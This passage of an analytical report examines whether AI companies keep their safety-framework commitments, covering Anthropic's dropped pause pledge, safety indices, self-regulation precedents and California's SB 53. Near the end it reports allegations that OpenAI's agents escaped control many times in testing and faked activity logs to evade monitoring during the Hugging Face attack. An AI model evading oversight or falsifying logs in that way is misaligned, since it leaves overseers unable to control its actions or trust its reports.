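Zhu notes that this pattern fits what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation displays a formal rule but doesn't follow it in practice. But Zhu does not infer a motive, since the people who write changelogs may just be keener to describe what they added.

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse, but there is no sign that it helped. A company can justify a revision at length without listing what it changed, so Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

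Companies replaced nine files without changing the version number, mostly to fix typos and similar errors. But in March 2025, less than two months after publishing its framework, Meta narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones to models that exceed them. The Seoul commitments also cover models that only match the most advanced ones.

### How far to trust these figures

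No second person checked the coding independently. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped with the first pass and then repeated it three times, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Two other versions of Claude coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. Agreement on that second question was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667.

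The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate moved only from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient rate dropped from 53 to 30. Both also depend on how finely the text is divided, and they fall to 49 and 20 per cent when changes are counted by section instead of by commitment. With only eight pairs from six companies, and no comparison with other documents such as privacy policies, nobody can say whether AI companies are unusually bad at this. The finding that readers cannot rely on a company's own summary of its revisions is much better supported than any of the percentages.

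### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the most disputed of these revisions. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It divides the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and measures that Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons.

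In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the overall danger from its models. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that are explicitly not binding.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the safeguards for later thresholds might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough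 to be sure of meeting them, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if it stopped training models, according to Futurism.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a different argument, that Anthropic could describe the danger more frankly if doing so didn't carry an automatic penalty. Under the old policy, if staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop work for years while its competitors carried on. This had put pressure on him to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, and he expected that pressure to grow.

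The pressure he describes is real, but it arose because the old policy imposed a burdensome consequence and let Anthropic judge its own models. Anthropic removed the consequence, but it could have kept it and had an outsider judge the models instead. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the think tank GovAI, that version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic responded to this kind of criticism in part with version 3.2, which lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request a review.

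Other critics objected to the broken expectation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed for revision, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

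Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They argue that a company is better off admitting it won't pause than leaving in place a promise it won't honour, and that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They say a pause would have been a credible alarm, while a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would get far less attention.

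The timing is also somewhat suspicious. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with misalignment risks. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. However, Anthropic had just voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

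### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version of the policy, which allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if others do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if others did not match them.

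Other companies wrote similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, and OpenAI disclosed this in the framework's changelog. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version lets the company consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk it would add beyond that already posed by competitors' models.

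These clauses make compliance much harder to check. To check whether OpenAI may lower a safeguard, an outsider has to know how dangerous a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, and companies publish little about either. A company that wants to use the clause has no better access to its rivals' secrets, so it would be partly guessing.

A clause of this kind can also raise standards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, if it can do so at similar cost. The companies' recent statements about slowing down are less promising. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But no company has offered to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that every such call depends on several companies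 in several countries stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify.

### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute treats these changes as an industry-wide retreat. For its summer 2026 index, seven AI researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

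| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

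Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI would have kept its C+ with 0.02 more points, and the institute does not publish the individual grades, so readers cannot see how closely the reviewers agreed.

The reviewers called the weakened pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse its change. Anthropic still has the best grade for its framework. The grade compares the current framework with a fixed standard, so a company that started with strong commitments can weaken them a lot and still score higher than rivals that promised less.

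The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the institute organised to call for prohibiting superintelligence for the time being. Its panel includes the founder of Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) notes that the institute condemned Anthropic in a November 2026 statement for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

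This is a good reason to treat the grades with caution, since they depend on the reviewers' judgement. It matters much less for the finding about weakened pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Zhu compared them and found looser rules on halting or releasing risky models at all four companies.

### Telling adaptation from retreat

A framework that never changed would soon be useless, so the mere fact of a revision proves nothing. Five questions help in judging one:

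1. Did the company list the change and say which way it went?
2. Was the old rule about to cost the company something?
3. Can an outsider check the new rule as easily as the old one?
4. Does the company's reason explain this particular change?
5. What has the company done since?

The first three are the easiest to answer from public documents.

| Change | Listed? | Old rule about to bind? | New rule as easy to check? | Likely reading |
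|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test interval, three months to six | Yes | Yes, the company had just missed it | Yes | Adaptation, at a lower standard |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Yes, in general terms | Not yet, but the company expected it to | No | Retreat, openly explained |
| Google DeepMind's "2x" threshold | Partly, as "sharpened" | Unknown | No | Retreat, poorly explained |
| xAI's ceiling on dishonesty | No | Yes, one model had passed by a single point | No | Retreat, unexplained |

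The fourth question is useful because companies tend to give one large reason for many changes. The difficulty of stopping state hackers fairly explains why Anthropic no longer promises to do it alone, but not why it stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that need investigation. Keeping that list would take little effort and needs no help from competitors.

Anthropic has since kept several of its new promises. It published a Risk Report with version 3.0 and another in August, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed in between. The company also archives its old Roadmap goals with their original wording and target dates, which makes it harder to revise them silently. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months ahead of schedule. But Anthropic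 set that goal and judged its own success, and some of the other goals, such as launching research projects, were easy.

In November 2026 Anthropic did something close to what it had stopped promising to do. It delayed the start of its next model's main training by six weeks or more, from November to January, to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down.

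The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic dropped the promise because it would never hold back a model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so the delay may not have been much of a sacrifice. Amodei also describes the steps as voluntary, which means Anthropic decides when they end. Under the old policy, outsiders could have called it a breach if training resumed before the safeguards were ready.

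## What predicts whether a rule is followed

Legal penalties evidently don't fully explain whether a rule is followed. Anthropic held back its next training run, scheduled to start in November 2026, although nobody could have fined it for starting on time. In New York City, some employers paid for audits of their hiring tools but declined to publish them, even though the city can fine employers for each day they use an unaudited tool. The rules described so far also differ in how precise they are, how burdensome they are to follow, whether they set a deadline, and who checks compliance.

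| Rule | How specific | Cost to the follower | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty | Observed follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Mostly vague | Low to high | None | Nobody | None | 53% of indicators, or 50% without default points |
| Seoul promise to publish a framework | Fairly specific | Low | February 2025 | Nobody official | None | 12 of 20 companies |
| xAI's ceiling on dishonesty | A number | High if a model fails | Every release | xAI | None at the time | 1 or 2 of 3 releases |
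| OpenAI's pledge of computing power | A share of an unpublished total | High | July 2027 | Nobody | None | Unknown, but behind in the first year |
| New York's bias audits | Specific, but employers judge whether they are covered | Moderate, plus the risk of lawsuits | Every year | City department, mostly after complaints | Up to $1,500 a day | 18 audits from 391 employers, rate unknown |
| Canada's impact assessments | Specific | Staff time | Before launch | Treasury Board staff | Discipline, unused by 2022 | Roughly 15 to 70% published |
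| US AI inventories | Specific, but unclear who had to publish | Staff time | March 2022 | White House budget office | None | About half of agencies known to have used AI |
| US safeguards for high-impact AI | Specific | High | April 2026 | Mainly the agencies | Must stop using the system | 2 of 15 agencies clearly complied |
| UK algorithm records | Specific | Staff time | End of 2025 | Central government | None | Target met, by the government's account |

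Nobody should rank the rules by the last column, because the figures count different things. But some patterns are visible.

The burden a duty imposes is the most consistent predictor of whether it is followed, with lighter duties followed more often. The best evidence comes from comparing duties within a single rule, because the same scorers assess the same organisations. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, but only five published the results of adversarial tests. All 12 frameworks that companies published under the Seoul commitments have a process for updating the document, but only eight have a condition for halting development. The pattern is less clear than these figures suggest, because light duties often consist of writing something that outsiders can find, while burdensome ones such as guarding model weights mostly leave no such evidence. There are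 also exceptions, such as Anthropic applying burdensome filters to Claude Opus 4 before it knew that the model needed them.

Deadlines seem to affect when organisations act more than whether they act. Six companies released a framework or a draft in the month of the Paris summit, but the six that had published neither by that spring had still published neither a year or so later. US agencies had demonstrably carried out similar shares of the duties that had deadlines and those that did not.

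In these cases, precise wording has no clear relationship with whether a rule is followed. It mainly makes violations easier to prove. For example, xAI clearly exceeded its limit on model dishonesty, but nobody could prove a similar breach of a promise to "invest in" security.

The only evidence on fines comes from New York, where the number of employers the law covers is unknown. None of these rules came with regular inspections by an independent body that had the power to act on what it found, so the AI cases can't show how well such inspections would work.

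### Two correlations that are nearly one

Sixteen companies made similar commitments to the White House, so their scores can be compared. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum and early signatories scored higher on average. The Forum's six members averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed in September.

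These are almost the same finding, because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only July signatory that was not a member, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. That suggests membership, or something else the members share, matters more than signing early, but a single company is very little evidence.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for Forum membership itself on two of the 30 indicators, both about sharing information. Without those two, the averages are 73 and 42 per cent, which narrows the gap from 34 points to about 30. The default points have the opposite effect, because seven of the ten non-members but only one member received four points each for marking audio and images that their flagship products did not make. With the default points removed as well, members average 72 per cent and non-members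 36 per cent, so the scoring did not create the gap.

Compliance varies a good deal from one commitment to another. These figures come from the individual scores and omit watermarking because of the default points.

| Commitment | Forum members | Others | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% | 65 |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% | 50 |
| Sharing information on risks | 83% | 35% | 48 |
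| Security of model weights, without Palantir | 44% | 0% | 44 |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| Public reports on models | 81% | 54% | 27 |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% | 23 |

Company size does not explain the differences in scores. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, though it had signed late. IBM and Nvidia scored 53 and 50 per cent, far behind the much smaller Anthropic and OpenAI.

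Business model fits the results better. All six members were building large general-purpose models, while companies such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce mainly sold other products. The gap between the two groups is wide on attacking models to find flaws and on protecting model weights, which are routine concerns for companies that build such models. It is narrowest on social projects, which any big technology firm could take up. Wang and colleagues doubt that some of the commitments made sense for every signatory.

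Forum members may also have had more to publish. A company that releases a major model usually writes a long technical report about it, which gives scorers more places to find evidence of compliance. A higher score could therefore reflect more publishing, better conduct, or both.

Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that the early signatories, who joined in July, were already doing much of what they promised. They considered whether the July group had more time to publish its documents, but both groups had more than 15 months. The wording of the July pledge supports their explanation, because it defined the pledge's scope by naming existing models, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, all of which belonged to signatories.

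The Forum may also have helped, since it publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But Amazon and Meta outscored every non-member despite joining only in May 2024, seven months before the cut-off, which left little time for membership to affect their scores.

To measure the effect of membership, researchers would need scores from before and after:

effect of membership = members' improvement − non-members' improvement

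Forum members now lead other companies by more than 30 points, but they may have had a similar lead before the Forum existed. If members would have scored 60 per cent then and the other companies 27 per cent, both groups would have improved by about 14 points since, and the effect of membership would be zero. Nobody has those earlier scores for AI companies, but comparable figures exist for the chemical industry.

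### Chemical companies that regulated themselves

US chemical manufacturers launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Their trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but the codes did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

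King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used a federal register in which US factories must report their toxic emissions, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were in the programme, and by 1996 the number had grown to 160. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they are, then compared each plant with others like it:

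relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

Firms were more likely to join if their plants were dirtier than peer plants, or if the firms were larger, better known or more dependent on chemicals.

Members did not clean up faster than other firms. In the simpler calculations they improved more slowly, but this gap was no longer statistically significant after allowing for lasting differences between firms. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped members improve faster.

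The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so Responsible Care would have looked like a great success without the comparison group. Improvement also sped up after the programme began, but mainly among firms outside it. King and Lenox tentatively suggest that the programme drew attention to the firms that had not joined.

The study's models explain only a small part of the variation between firms. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study also covers only toxic emissions, not workplace accidents or the other matters in the codes.

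*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reviewed this and later research on the programme and identified three recurring problems. Poor performers join to improve their image, members put in less effort than they promised, and firms that contribute nothing still benefit from the industry's better reputation. The review relies largely on studies by Lenox and his co-authors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

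In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later took a more hopeful view of self-regulation in general, writing that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure from campaigners or governments, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The chemical industry moved in this direction. It replaced its old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

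By contrast, King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the US nuclear operators' own safety institute had been very successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, they competed less with each other, and a powerful regulator backed it. It twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

Frontier AI differs from the chemical industry in ways that could make follow-through better or worse. In the 1980s most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a firm could share in the industry's reputation regardless of its own conduct. OpenAI and Google are household names and take more of the blame for their own failures, which gives them a stronger reason to behave well. But the law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and there is no comparable measure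 of how dangerous an AI company's conduct is. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Cutting waste can save a factory money, whereas a safety test mostly costs money and may delay a product.

### Clinical trials and a fine nobody paid

Medical research offers a larger test, of a binding law. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of the end of data collection for the main outcome. New regulations in 2017 clarified which trials were covered and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day.

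DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre wrote software for *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) to find every trial on the register whose results were due under those regulations. By 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9 per cent) on time and 2,686 (63.8 per cent) either on time or late. The on-time rate had stopped rising in July 2018.

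Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjustment for other differences. (This doesn't mean three times the rate. If universities reported 30 per cent of trials on time, companies would report about 57 per cent.) The quarter of sponsors with the most trials on the register had nearly 12 times the odds of the quarter with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4 per cent reported on time, which makes its agencies' patchy AI inventories less surprising.

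DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and good internal procedures help sponsors comply. This would also fit the White House scores, since Forum members often publish about their models and probably have staff assigned to do so. But experience and procedures can't be the only factors, because once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. This hints that when companies missed a deadline, slowness was less often the reason than it was for other sponsors.

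DeVito and colleagues estimated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have collected more than $4 billion in fines for clinical trial reporting violations by September 2019, but found no record that it had collected any. *Analyzing delays and enforcement challenges in FDA clinical trial reporting oversight*, by the campaign group UAEM, also reports that the agency has never fined a sponsor for these violations.

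Many trials still lack results despite the law. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and it put the share of trials without results at 29.6 per cent (FDA 2026). DeVito and colleagues found 36.2 per cent, but the two counts define the covered trials differently, so the improvement may not be real.

Individual warnings have worked much better than the general threat of a fine. By August 2021 the FDA had sent 57 sponsors a formal letter, the first step towards a fine, and more than 90 per cent of them had then supplied the missing information. The agency chose whom to warn, so other sponsors might not have responded as readily.

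*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a 2014 study in which Maruani and colleagues emailed the investigators of randomly chosen completed trials to remind them to report their results. Six months later, results were available for 24 per cent of those trials and 14 per cent of the others, so most trials had no results even after a reminder. A reminder adds no penalty, so some of the investigators who responded to it must have forgotten the duty, not known about it or put it off.

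Trial reporting is most comparable to AI rules that require publication, but even there the comparison fails in two ways. First, the register lists each trial with its completion date, so an official can see who is late and write to them. Someone could do the same with the Seoul signatories but not with New York's employers. Second, posting the results of a finished trial is a far smaller sacrifice than holding back a profitable model. Trial reporting therefore offers some guidance on whether an AI company will publish a model card, but very little on whether it would honour a promise to pause.

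### Four explanations

Researchers and critics explain follow-through in four main ways, and each explanation makes its own prediction.

| Explanation | An organisation should follow a rule when ... | AI evidence that fits | AI evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | outsiders can see whether it does | Companies describe their models' abilities but seldom their security | Anthropic applied costly safeguards to Claude Opus 4 |
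| Reputation | the public can blame it by name | At least eight US agencies published an inventory or explanation after researchers exposed the gaps | Six Seoul signatories ignored public lists of who had published |
| Threat of regulation | it expects a stricter law otherwise | Anthropic took some 2023 pledges off its website after the White House changed hands | Companies published frameworks in February 2025, just after the same change |
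| Competitive pressure | doing so will not help a rival | Four leading companies weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone | Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 |

The way companies revise their frameworks gives decoupling some support, though the evidence is fairly slender. *Silent Revision* compares decoupling with structural secrecy, another sociological idea, which Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation with many specialists, nobody has all the information, so important things go unrecorded without anyone hiding them. This would leave gaps in a company's account of its revisions, but the account would be no vaguer about weakened commitments than about strengthened ones. Companies were vaguer about the weakened ones, as decoupling predicts, but the difference was clear only on the study's strict count.

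Concern for reputation can explain why companies join a scheme without explaining whether they follow it. Jennifer Nash found that the environmental codes of US trade associations emerged in industries that the public and government did not trust. King and Lenox point out that an association in that position can improve the industry's image instead of its conduct. Reputation and decoupling therefore predict much the same behaviour as long as outsiders can't see what companies do. The predictions differ once that conduct becomes visible, because a company that cares about its reputation should then improve. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes an encouraging example from European trial reporting, where campaigners used a public tracker of missing results to press for change and research institutions then improved rapidly.

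The regulatory explanation is hard to test with AI companies because several governments were moving in different directions at once. In early 2025 a company might have expected less regulation from Washington and more from Brussels. The nuclear case is better evidence, but nuclear plants faced an existing regulator that could close them, not just the possibility of a future law.

Competitive pressure best explains which promises AI companies have abandoned. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause kept publishing frameworks, which takes little effort and gives rivals no advantage. This explanation implies that companies would keep a promise to pause if it also bound their competitors, but nobody has tried that.

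None of the four factors explains why small trial sponsors did so much worse than large ones, or why officials so often blame a shortage of staff. Some organisations lack the people or routines to comply. The evidence is not conclusive, but it is most consistent with capacity affecting which organisations comply, while cost, competition and visibility affect which duties they neglect.

### Whether insiders can speak

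Testing these explanations properly would require knowing what companies do internally, and much of that information comes from staff. For example, a departing team leader and people who spoke to Fortune revealed that OpenAI had been slow to start fulfilling its pledge of computing power.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said it had not dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not specify what they had done.

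Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

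The two accounts could describe the same event, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule during a legitimate conversation about safety. To judge whether OpenAI punished the three for their safety work, an outsider would need to know what they shared, whether the policy clearly covered it, and how the company had treated other employees who broke the same policy. Chan's report contains none of this information, so the dismissals do not prove that OpenAI retaliated.

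The dismissals could still affect what outsiders learn. The researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about them had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let third-party monitors work inside it. Even if the three dismissed employees did break the rules, a colleague who doesn't know exactly where the line is may decide to tell an evaluator less. Fewer warnings would then reach the public, just as New York's helpline produced few complaints about hiring tools. A company could therefore appear to break more promises than others because its staff speak more freely.

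## Deciding how far to rely on a frontier safety framework

California protects some AI company employees who report a broken safety promise, but the protection depends partly on which document contains the promise. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, staff who manage a developer's most serious risks may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the developer has broken the Act, and it may not punish them for doing so. A developer breaks the Act if it ignores the safety framework the Act requires, but not if it ignores a separate, voluntary policy. Even then, these staff may report a specific and substantial danger to the public. The Act does not list private evaluators such as METR among those whom staff may tell.

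Several companies now have two safety documents, one to comply with the law and one of their own. Before relying on a promise, a reader should check which document contains it.

### What California requires

SB 53 requires a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, for example by helping to make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

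The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of models used only inside the company. The Act does not set the thresholds, prescribe a safeguard or require an independent audit. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. The company sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public cannot see them.

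Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers amended the bill to cut this maximum from $10 million and to end public disclosure of the assessments of internal use. Gallagher doubts that such a fine deters anyone, since Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that it had broken the law would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

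The Act gives no agency the job of regularly checking whether companies follow their frameworks. State lawmakers say it is unclear whether AI companies are complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The state has already opened registration for these developers, which should make it easier to tell who is bound by the law. Nobody could tell that for New York City's hiring law.

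A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits don't start until 2028.

*Silent Revision* notes that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a safety and security framework and send each update to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The office may therefore see more than the public does. OpenAI, for example, publishes only a summary of its EU framework. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code. As adopted in 2024, it allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

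### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times. The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on ambiguous wording. The September complaint, about missing risk assessments, is stronger.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53. It describes three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier. The company had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but The Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

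OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. Its best defence is probably that in the new framework it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But OpenAI also says there that it currently estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. SB 53 required it to publish a summary of any such estimate for Astra, and if it made none, it did not do what its own framework describes.

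The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's November 2026 complaint against OpenAI cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

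California is seeking financial penalties and a court order to stop the risky testing. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

SB 53 may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack is not known to have caused any. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so the attack might meet that definition. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told the site he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack if it had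 become law.

The suit also matters for voluntary promises, because part of it concerns what OpenAI told the public. If the state wins on that point, a company could be liable for a misleading assurance even if it appeared only in a document that no law required.

### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that it would use this framework to comply with the law, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go further than the law requires.

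Gallagher objects that the legally binding text is much thinner than the voluntary one. She writes that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor who checked Anthropic against it would probably find full compliance. Anthropic had welcomed SB 53 because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months after publishing the new framework, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this because the promise was in the voluntary document.

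Anthropic has a reasonable defence. A company that risks a fine for missing its own targets will set easier targets. If SB 53 had covered the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's lawyers might have removed the ambitious parts, leaving only one thin document instead of a thin one and a fuller one. This is a criticism of the law, which penalises companies for breaking their own rules but sets few minimum standards for those rules.

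Changes to the binding document are also harder to trace than changes to the voluntary policy. *Silent Revision* found that Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions up to July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from its website, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. For the voluntary policy, Anthropic has published marked-up copies of every revision since version 2.2.

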